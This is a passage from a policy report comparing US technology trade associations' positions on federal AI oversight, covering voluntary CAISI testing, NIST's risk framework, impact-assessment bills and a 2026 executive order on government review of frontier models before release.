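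Officials would still have needed a separate legal power to stop a release. The reports could equally have weakened the case for such a power if they had shown that developers tested thoroughly and found little danger. NetChoice could answer that officials can pressure companies without formal powers, and Hedger later accused earlier administrations of pressuring technology companies over social media. The risk of such pressure is a reason to limit BIS's questions and publish its procedures, which CCIA's proposals on the questionnaire would have partly done.

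### The repeal

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, President Trump rescinded Biden's order through an order that cancelled many of his predecessor's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

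In January 2025, before Trump repealed the order, Hedger complained in NetChoice's *Good Intentions, Bad Execution* of previous Biden orders that "restricted AI development". In June 2026 he recalled that NetChoice had "celebrated" the repeal because, he said, Biden's order would have slowed innovation to the speed of the federal bureaucracy. That describes the reporting duty poorly, since it did not require developers to wait for officials. The Chamber and CCIA had asked BIS in October 2024 only for fewer and better-protected reports, so the repeal went well beyond what either had requested.

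## Voluntary testing and NIST standards as the preferred alternative

President Trump's repeal of Biden's order ended the reporting duty, but the Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up within NIST in response to the order, and renamed it CAISI. ITI, BSA and TechNet have all asked Congress to make CAISI permanent. They also want companies to manage AI risks by following NIST's voluntary standards, above all the AI Risk Management Framework.

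### The four functions of NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. ANSI (2025), the private body that coordinates American standard-setting, recommended the framework for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describing it as a flexible method that NIST had developed with extensive help from companies.

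Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, wants to sell its model as a coding assistant that can run commands on a customer's computer. Under "govern", Larch decides who is responsible for the product's risks, names an executive who can halt the release, and gives staff a way to report problems. Under "map", it works out who will use the assistant and what could go wrong, such as the assistant deleting a customer's files or a criminal using it to write malware.

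"Measure" means testing for those problems. Larch finds that the assistant deletes files without permission in 8 of 1,000 practice tasks, and its testers get working malware from it in 30 of 200 attempts. Under "manage", Larch decides what to do about these results. It requires customers to confirm every deletion and adds a filter that cuts the malware successes to 4 in 200, then has to decide whether that rate is low enough.

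NIST does not answer that last question, because its framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Larch could release the assistant, a more cautious company could hold it back, and both would be following the framework. A company's claim to follow it is therefore better evidence of how the company works than of how safe its model is. This is a problem for TechNet's idea that regulators should presume that companies that follow the framework meet key legal obligations, since Larch would benefit from the presumption whichever limit it chose.

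### What happens in a CAISI test

A CAISI agreement lets testers from outside the company evaluate its models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give CAISI access to models before release, and CAISI can also assess models already on the market. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see everything the model can do, including what the safeguards would normally block.

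According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI concentrates on what its mandate calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Specialists from other parts of government may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. Some tests can take place in classified settings. The results can therefore reach the developer and officials in several agencies without necessarily becoming public.

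Say Larch finishes training on November 9, gives CAISI a version without safeguards the next day, and plans to release the model on December 1. On November 24 the testers tell Larch that the model broke into a practice network that no earlier model had breached. Larch could strengthen its safeguards and ask for another test, sell the model only to customers it has vetted, or release it unchanged on December 1. NIST describes the expected response as "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI cannot require any.

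The test would still have been useful if Larch had ignored it, because officials would have had a week's warning that such a model was coming and could have started repairing the government's own networks. Larch could fairly point out that its customers would never see the version CAISI tested. The result shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past its safeguards, so Larch and CAISI might reasonably disagree about how much it should delay the release.

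### The attempt to put the institute into law

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then the associations that valued it were already trying to secure its funding and establish it in law.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024), BSA and four advocacy and research groups organised a letter in April 2024, signed by more than 80 organisations, companies and universities, asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full. That summer, more than 45 organisations, including BSA and ITI, sent a letter urging the Senate and House committees to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators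 Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* presents the second letter as support for the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young.

The broadest appeal was a letter that ITI and ARI (2024) sent to the leaders of both parties in Congress on October 21, 2024. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group for AI safeguards. By then committees had advanced Cantwell and Young's bill and a House counterpart, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. ITI and ARI asked the two chambers to agree on a final text by year's end and to provide resources for an institute that would do research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation".

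BSA and TechNet signed the October letter, while the US Chamber, NetChoice and CCIA did not. All seven developers compared in the first section (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in their own names. So did groups that wanted much stricter rules, such as the Center for AI Policy. Companies and safety groups could both sign because the letter did not specify whether the testing should be voluntary. Companies could see a permanent institute as a substitute for regulation, while safety groups could see it as a first step toward regulation.

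TechNet also endorsed both bills separately. It praised the institute's work on testing methods and standard measurements for frontier models, and mentioned that several TechNet members belonged to the institute's consortium. Congress did not pass either bill before its term ended.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never had the power to impose any. The name changed again after Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre's official name is now CAISSI, though the associations call it CAISI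 in their 2026 requests to Congress.

Those requests differ in strength. Flynn, testifying for ITI in June 2026, asked Congress to codify CAISI and increase its funding. He called its work on model capabilities and security standards critical, and presented the request as a way to build on Trump's executive order of that month. He supported a $215 million increase for BIS, the export control agency, but named no sum for CAISI. BSA also asked for codification in its July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee.

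TechNet's 2026 position is less clear. It endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act as one of nine bills, most of them about education, data, energy or the workforce. The 2024 bill of that name would have codified the institute, but TechNet's summary of the 2026 bill describes a national AI strategy and better federal coordination on standards, and does not mention the centre or testing. TechNet's 2024 endorsement named the institute, so it is much clearer evidence that TechNet wanted codification.

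On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would codify CAISI and rename it again. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee also approved a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws and voluntary resources for documenting models. Obernolte was separately drafting a larger bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would codify CAISI, set frontier safety rules and preempt many state laws. An association that supports codifying CAISI therefore does not necessarily support the rest of that bill.

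### The Chamber, NetChoice and CCIA

We found no statement by the US Chamber, NetChoice or CCIA for or against codifying the institute. Their absence from the 2024 letters is only weak evidence of their views. CCIA did sign a joint letter on AI that year, in which it and TechNet (2024) asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data.

CCIA has at least been willing to work with CAISI, and in March 2026 it answered the centre's request for information about the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. CCIA (2026) wanted federal policy to be consistent with NIST's emerging frameworks and to leave room for different approaches to safety. That position is compatible with a voluntary CAISI, but also with abolishing CAISI and keeping the rest of NIST.

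The Chamber came closer to an endorsement. In comments to the White House science office, Richards (2025) strongly supported the AI Action Plan, and NIST later said that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements partly to reflect that plan. The Chamber's support for the plan does not necessarily mean it wanted every part of it in statute. NetChoice had the most reason to hesitate, because Hedger doubted how voluntary an agreement with the government can be.

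### The case for voluntary standards

The most familiar argument is that voluntary standards are faster, because NIST can revise guidance without waiting for Congress to change a law or an agency to finish a rule. Experience under the Biden order gives this some support. BIS sent out its first mandatory survey within 90 days, but it took almost eleven months to propose a permanent rule and had not finished it when Trump repealed the order. In that time, the Commerce Department set up an institute and signed testing agreements with two developers.

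The same flexibility let the next administration rename the institute and renegotiate its agreements within two years. A standard that changes with each election is less useful to customers comparing models and gives companies little of the certainty that ITI and ARI said a law would provide, though a developer might welcome changes that suit it.

The argument from expertise is better. Developers know their models well, and testers may need their help to bring out a model's full abilities. Congress could order Larch to hand over a model, but could not easily make its engineers work hard to show officials the model at its most dangerous. A clumsy test might miss an ability that criminals would discover within a week, and falsely reassure everyone. But mandatory testing does not rule out cooperation. Banks cooperate with examiners they cannot turn away, partly because they will have to deal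 with them again.

International acceptance matters to companies that sell the same model in many countries. ITI and ARI warned that without its own institute, the United States risked letting other countries write the rules. Flynn wanted the government to persuade foreign governments to drop duplicate certification where international certificates already exist. If Britain and Japan accepted the American tests, Larch could prepare for one set of tests instead of three. But foreign officials would have little reason to trust tests whose results they cannot see. They might also distrust the centre because its mandate, as NIST describes it, includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

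Supporters of voluntary testing also expect companies to tell the government more if they don't fear being punished for it. This is plausible for cybersecurity, where a company may hesitate to report a weakness if the report could be used in a lawsuit. Flynn asked Congress for a long-term renewal of a 2015 law, due to expire on September 30, 2026, that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. ITI's own example shows that voluntary cooperation may depend on legislation. Congress could also require companies to submit models for testing and give similar protection to what the tests reveal.

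### Declining, withholding and ignoring

The main weaknesses of voluntary testing are that developers may decline to take part, choose what to share, and ignore what the testers find.

Participation improved in 2026 but stayed incomplete. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, for a total of five. Amazon, Cohere and Meta had not signed agreements, although all three had signed the letter asking Congress to make the institute permanent. Their position in May shows that a company can support codification without signing a testing agreement, though they may have signed later or given officials informal access.

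Developers have a commercial reason to avoid voluntary testing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an essay on a draft of the June 2026 executive order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accepted that a laboratory that submits its model for review will release it later than one that does not, but they thought the security benefits were worth the delay. If one developer waits a month for CAISI to review its model and a rival doesn't, the rival may win customers by being less careful. A mandatory test would delay both, so a developer that volunteers might do better if testing were mandatory for its rivals too.

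In voluntary testing, which version of a model a developer shares can matter as much as whether it takes part. NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced safeguards, which implies that they don't always. Suppose Larch's model can complete 40 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses nine requests in ten. Testers with only the public version might see it complete about 4. If someone later found a way around the refusals, the model could complete roughly ten times as many of these tasks as the government's tests had suggested. Compulsory testing would have the same problem unless the law specified which version a developer must provide.

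Outsiders cannot easily judge how often developers ignore CAISI's findings. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements, but the total does not show how many evaluations found a danger or whether the developer then fixed it. Some of CAISI's public assessments covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, so they are not evidence of how American developers respond to its warnings.

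The Federation of American Scientists, which had signed the 2024 letters, complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given CAISI's evaluations, but the claim is nearly accurate for the evidence available to a customer or a journalist.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed another voluntary agreement, an accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside audit of those controls, and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It included Meta, which was not among CAISI's five partners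 in May, but auditing a company's controls does not test its models. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time, going further than ITI or TechNet did when they asked for a permanent CAISI.

### What CAISI could afford

For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the centre up to $10 million. If one technical specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, that budget would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the British institute's budget at about eight times as much, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test.

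Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of the British figure, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. He called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure, so the dispute was more about the amount and timing than about whether to increase funding.

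CAISI's testing workload can be heavy. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would be testing an average of two models at any time if each test took 30 days, the review window in the final order, and six if each took 90 days, as the draft order would have allowed. The House bills that would make CAISI license outside auditors would add to this work.

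The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in the job before officials reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Outside partners still published some work. In late October the company Scale released a test of AI risks in chemistry, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

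Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped that closer ties to the president would bring the centre more money. Both could be right. A law codifying the centre could require it to publish its results and could protect its director from dismissal without cause. The October 2024 letter that ITI helped lead asked Congress for legal authority and resources, but not for either of these protections.

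## Impact assessments for high-risk uses

BSA wanted Congress to regulate the use of AI to make important decisions about people. In Senate testimony in September 2023, Espinel said that best-practice documents, including BSA's 2021 framework against bias, were no longer enough. She asked Congress to require companies that built or used AI for high-risk purposes to run risk-management programmes, carry out yearly impact assessments, and publicly certify that they had done both.

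BSA counted a use as high-risk if the AI determined someone's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to places open to the public. Software that suggests fonts for a document would be exempt. Companies could release a model without anyone's approval. Espinel did not ask for outside auditors or published assessments, so the public might see only the certificate.

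Impact assessments were already familiar from privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia, which required them for activities such as selling personal data, and more states were about to follow. BSA's members also had a commercial reason to want a law. Espinel argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and those businesses are the members' customers.

### Who would assess what

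Developers and deployers would each have to assess high-risk systems, covering the aspects they can observe. A deployer's assessment would include how closely people check the system's decisions and whether anyone has complained.

BSA also wanted to limit developers' responsibility. In testimony to a House subcommittee that October, Espinel objected to part of a 2022 privacy bill that could have held software suppliers responsible for their customers' discriminatory decisions. She said a supplier might have no way of knowing what data the customer had used.

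This division works only if the two companies share information. A deployer cannot judge whether the training data suits its own applicants if the developer keeps the details secret. A law that required each company to assess only what it could see would leave that question unanswered.

### A hiring tool and a weapons test

Suppose a software company, Alder, sells a tool that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. Alder trained the tool to predict which applicants would stay for a year, as a stand-in for being a good employee. Alder's impact assessment should examine who tends to leave early, and why. If mothers left more often because the chain changed their shifts at short notice, the tool may have learned to mark down applicants who resemble them.

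Espinel illustrated this problem with an algorithm that hospitals used to predict patients' future needs from past healthcare costs. Black patients historically had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were just as sick.

The supermarket's part of the assessment starts with the tool's results. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool puts forward 300 of the men and 180 of the women. A woman's chance of an interview is then 60% of a man's. The chain can record this, have staff reread the rejected applications, and ask Alder to predict something other than length of service. Alder could not have measured the gap without the chain's figures, and no single applicant could have noticed it.

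The same assessment could easily miss other problems. If only 20 applicants are blind, the tool would put forward about six of them at the men's rate. But even a tool that treated them exactly like the men would put forward four or fewer about one time in four, so a result of four would prove little. If the chain finished its assessment in January and started using the tool for warehouse jobs in February, the tool could go wrong there for eleven months before the next yearly check. The chain can compare groups only if it is allowed to use data on sex, race and disability. Espinel complained that the 2022 privacy bill did not clearly allow companies to test their products for unequal effects.

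Larch, the imaginary frontier developer, instead wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It recruits 200 people without specialist training and gives them a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half can use only the internet, and half can also use the model with its safeguards removed. In the first group 10 of 100 succeed, compared with 30 of 100 in the second, so the model has tripled the success rate at something Larch never designed it to do.

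Larch's test has its own gaps. The harmless task may be easier or harder than the real one, volunteers working for a week may not get as far as a determined group working for a year, and someone may later connect the model to better tools. The test also doesn't measure whether the model would treat job applicants fairly.

Now suppose Alder builds its next hiring tool on Larch's model. The supermarket will again examine applications, interviews and complaints. It could do this perfectly and still not learn whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, because the hiring tool doesn't use the model for that. An impact assessment starts from a purpose and the people it affects, and Larch may know neither when it finishes training the model. Larch could still list "criminal misuse" as a possible harm, but it would need a capability test to find out how serious the danger was.

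An impact assessment is a poor substitute for testing a frontier model, but it is still worth doing because a model that cannot complete any weapons task can nonetheless discriminate against people. By 2026, BSA itself wanted any rule on frontier models to include a capabilities test.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Two months after Espinel's Senate testimony, the Republican John Thune, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and four other senators introduced a bill along similar lines. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) created two tiers of AI system, high-impact and critical-impact. A system fell into either tier only if its use posed a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. The table lists the main duties in the bill's original text.

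| | High-impact | Critical-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Decisions on access to housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance | Decisions on collecting biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice |
| Deployer's report or assessment | Transparency report to the Commerce Department before use and every year | Risk assessment at least 30 days before public release, with an update at least every two years |
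| Certification | None | Deployer certifies that the system meets Commerce's testing standards |
| Developer's duty | Give the deployer the information it needs to comply | The same |

The bill addressed developers' secrecy by requiring them to tell their customers about the training data, the model's known risks and the uses they permitted or prohibited. It did not require anyone to disclose trade secrets.

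Commerce would have had little control over releases. A critical-impact deployer had 90 days after finishing its assessment to report on it, so the department might first read about a system 60 days after its public release. The bill also barred the department from stopping a release because of the report's contents. Commerce could impose fines of up to $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater, but could ban a deployment only if the company had intentionally broken the law.

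The bill's self-certification was more demanding than BSA's. BSA's proposal would have a company certify that it had a risk programme and had done its assessments, while the bill would have it certify that the system met standards written by Commerce, with advice from a committee drawn from companies, universities and non-profit groups. A company could not sign a certificate if it would have discovered, by taking reasonable care, that the certificate was false. Outsiders would not necessarily check, but a false certificate would be easier to recognise because there would be a standard to compare it with.

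The original bill might not have covered the supermarket's hiring tool. It defined significant risk as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration harm, and a lost interview might not have qualified. The bill also covered systems that put constitutional rights at risk, but the Constitution does not generally restrain private employers. Congress later printed a 2024 version that loosened the definition of risk and added rights under federal law, including protection from job discrimination. But this version covered hiring systems that "violate" those rights, rather than systems that put them at risk, so the supermarket could have argued that it owed no report until someone proved that its tool discriminated.

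Under either version, Larch could have released its model without assessing it, because a general-purpose model belonged to neither tier until someone put it to a listed use. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wanted to add advanced general-purpose systems to the critical-impact tier. It also wanted Commerce to be able to block systems that presented an unacceptable risk of harm. Those changes would have turned the bill into a form of model approval, which BSA's proposal avoided.

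The Senate Commerce Committee approved the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) on July 31, 2024, according to the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). The committee did not send the bill to the full Senate until December 18, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it never became law.

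### Which associations would accept a legal duty

BSA and ITI both welcomed the bill in November 2023. BSA's *Bipartisan AI Bill Shows Growing Consensus on Countering Bias* (2023) called the bill's approach a "critical step" against discrimination and promised to work with the sponsors, but did not endorse the text. BSA described the approach as having both developers and users assess high-risk systems. The bill instead had deployers do the assessments and developers supply information, so it required less of developers than BSA's own proposal did.

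The Office of Senator John Thune's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* collects supportive quotations about the bill, including one from ITI's president, Jason Oxman. He welcomed its "common-sense provisions" and asked lawmakers to define high-risk AI by its use, not by the sector using it. The 2024 version moved in that direction. For infrastructure, for example, it covered only AI decisions about operational components involved in direct management. Oxman did not object to the assessments or the certification, but he promised only further engagement, whereas IBM, a BSA member, said it supported the proposal.

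We found no statement on the bill by the US Chamber, CCIA, NetChoice or TechNet. TechNet endorsed seven other AI bills in September 2024, most of them about research, education and the workforce, but that doesn't show that it opposed this one. TechNet, the Chamber and CCIA have all discussed similar duties elsewhere.

In its October federal policy framework, TechNet (2023) accepted that Congress could require transparency or audit reports for high-risk uses. But it excluded much of what BSA wanted to cover, repeating its argument to NTIA that further duties would, for now, only duplicate discrimination law. By that argument, the supermarket would not have to produce a new report. TechNet also did not rule out government approval of AI systems, but wanted it to depend on the risk of the intended use. It warned that broad approval requirements would entrench the leading companies.

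The claim of duplication is only partly right. Discrimination law already prohibits the supermarket from rejecting women because of their sex, but a required assessment would add a duty to check for such discrimination. A woman who never learns that software scored her application is unlikely to sue, and without a comparison of men's and women's results, her lawyer would have little evidence to show a court. A company might fear the duty because, if it recorded the 60% figure and kept using the tool, the record could become evidence against it. Congress could limit how courts use assessments, though too much protection would let companies document discrimination and do nothing about it.

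The US Chamber was more hostile. In May 2025 its senior vice president, Heather (2025), cited Colorado's annual impact assessments in *Written Testimony of Sean Heather* as an example of European-style rules spreading to American states. He feared that "burdensome EU policies like these" would fragment the country's rules and stifle innovation. A single federal assessment would largely resolve the fragmentation, though his complaint about the burden would still apply. Heather did not say whether the Chamber could accept a lighter version of the requirement.

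CCIA's clearest statements also concern state bills. On January 27, 2026, CCIA (2026) announced that it would testify against Washington's Senate Bill 6284, which would require impact assessments from developers and deployers and let private citizens sue. It said the bill's vague standards could cover routine, low-risk uses and that the required assessments did not suit frequently updated products. CCIA wanted narrower rules and did not rule out assessments for clearly dangerous uses.

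The objection about updates depends on what triggers a new assessment. If the supermarket had to repeat its assessment whenever Alder changed the code, weekly updates would require 52 assessments a year. BSA proposed one a year. The Thune–Klobuchar bill required an additional report only when a deployer materially changed the purpose of a high-impact system or the type of data it used. That rule would probably have covered the move to warehouse jobs but not a routine software update.

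Earlier that month, in a letter to a New York Senate committee, CCIA (2026) argued that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and product liability laws already address many of AI's risks. It wanted new law only to fill clearly defined gaps that left demonstrable harms unaddressed. CCIA also warned against prescriptive rules, arguing that a law requiring two-factor authentication might have blocked passkeys, a newer way to log in. That is a good reason not to require a particular technique by law, but a duty to measure and record how a hiring tool treats applicants leaves the company free to change the tool.

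BSA (2026) did not mention impact assessments in its July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. It opposed requiring companies to routinely send regulators non-public information, and said regulators could request documents when they saw a potential violation. BSA may still support assessments that companies keep on file, but its 2026 position would be hard to reconcile with the yearly transparency reports in the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which it praised in 2023.

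## The 2026 executive order on government review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in software on its own. Because criminals could use such flaws to break into computer systems, Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that models like Mythos prompted White House officials to draft an order on government review.

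### The May letter and the cancelled signing

On May 14, ten trade associations asked for federal action in the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), which warned that AI was making software flaws quicker and cheaper to find. BSA and TechNet signed it, along with the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, the American Fintech Council, the Cybersecurity Coalition, the Cyber Threat Alliance, the Electronic Transactions Association, the Healthcare Leadership Council, the Independent Community Bankers of America and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association.

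The signatories wanted the government to work with AI companies on voluntary practices for developing, testing and deploying advanced models. They also asked for a stronger public system for cataloguing software flaws, more trained staff, and consistent incident-reporting rules, according to *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026). Salivio mentions no request for a fixed review period. Many of the signatories represent businesses that hackers might attack, and a community bank probably cares more about repairing its systems in time than about a developer launching on schedule. The US Chamber, CCIA, ITI and NetChoice did not sign.

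A week later, Trump was due to sign an order that would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days if the developer agreed. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House cancelled the ceremony on May 21, about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called that morning, reportedly to pass on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Days earlier, however, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

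Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable changes from the May draft. The final order cut the review window from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement was already in the draft, so opponents did not win it by delaying the order.

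### How a model comes under review

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House and other security officials.

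The order contains no compute threshold, a change that the law firm Jenner & Block noted in a client alert, *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). So the 3 × 10^26 operations that Larch, the imaginary developer, used for training would not determine whether its model is covered. A smaller model could be covered if it is very good at hacking, while a larger model that is poor at hacking would not be, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

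Larch cannot look up the threshold, but it can ask the government whether a model still in development meets it. A commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that most lab staff lack security clearances. The people building a model might therefore never see the tests that decide its status.

If the model is covered, Larch may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies that need to protect their systems. Larch and the government choose the partners together. The order requires safeguards for confidential information and intellectual property, but it does not specify which agency examines the model or what happens if the result is bad. Officials could warn Larch, start repairing government networks, or report software flaws to a new clearinghouse, which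 would coordinate repairs with industry. Nothing in the order lets them stop the release, so the testing is formally voluntary.

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public can wait longer than 30 days because the partners receive the model first. In Larch's earlier timetable, training finished on November 9, the government got access the next day and the launch was planned for December 1. Adding three weeks for partners to make repairs would move the public launch to December 22.

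| Length of government review | Partners get the model | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in industry wanted | November 24 | December 15 |
| 30 days, as in the signed order | December 10 | December 31 |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | February 8 | March 1 |

Even a 14-day review would have delayed the launch by two weeks, because Larch had not allowed for a partner phase. Larch could shorten that phase, but then a hospital would have less time to repair its systems before everyone had the model.

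The order does not name CAISI, the testing centre that ITI and BSA wanted Congress to make permanent. An intelligence agency decides which models are covered, while the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST. Making CAISI permanent, as Flynn proposed, would arguably correct the order as well as build on it, because it would give a larger role to a civilian body that developers already knew.

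### What the associations said in June

BSA, CCIA, ITI and TechNet all welcomed the order. BSA (2026) praised its "voluntary and phased approach" and wanted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models before criminals. It also hoped that friendly governments would set up similar voluntary partnerships so that companies would not face different arrangements in each country. BSA called the process "structured and transparent", although it is built around a classified benchmark. BSA may have meant that companies and security experts would have a regular part in the work.

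CCIA (2026) supported the order. It particularly welcomed the voluntary framework and the protections for confidential information, which it had also requested when Biden's officials proposed compulsory reports in 2024. Flynn, testifying to the Senate for ITI on June 11, called the order "constructive" and said it met an immediate need for developers, government and partners to coordinate.

TechNet applauded a "collaborative, innovation-driven approach" to cybersecurity. It did not mention the review window or say that taking part should remain voluntary, so its statement is weaker evidence of a view on government review than the statements from BSA and CCIA.

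We found no statement by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on the June order. In March, in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026), its policy chief, Neil Bradley, praised a separate White House plan for a single national AI law. He welcomed the prospect of an end to conflicting state rules and did not mention model testing. The Business Roundtable, another general business group, did welcome the June order.

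NetChoice was the only one of the six to criticise the order. Hedger expected Trump to use it lightly but saw a danger that a later president would use its vague powers to pressure technology companies. NetChoice feared that the framework would "not remain voluntary" without further safeguards or a national AI law passed by Congress.

Others shared the worry. In *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology, another trade group, acknowledged that the order tried to prevent mandatory review and hoped it would succeed. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance now at BGR, thought the shorter window was only a minor win for the industry, noting that the government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose who received them early.

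### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

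Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It had shown the government the model and planned to release it widely on June 26, but instead gave it to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

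The delay lasted only 12 days, much shorter than the 30 that opponents of the order had complained about. But OpenAI could not have known on June 26 how long it would last, and a fixed 30-day wait would have been easier to plan for than a request with no end date.

ITI had welcomed voluntary cooperation. It represented both of the developers whose models the government restricted, and BSA represented OpenAI. BSA, CCIA, ITI and NetChoice all commented before June 12, so their statements are not evidence that they approved of what came next. They may have said more about it later.

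In testimony about export controls in general the day before, Flynn told senators that broad measures imposed without consulting industry and allies could make American companies lose customers abroad. He also said a proposed law on tracking AI chips would give the impression of deepening government control over American technology. A sudden ban on foreigners using an American model could easily do the same.

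### Was NetChoice right?

NetChoice's prediction came true in substance, sooner than it expected and under the president it trusted, but not quite in the way Hedger had described. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with export controls, which do not depend on the June order. Officials had not finished writing the voluntary framework in June, so it did not become compulsory then.

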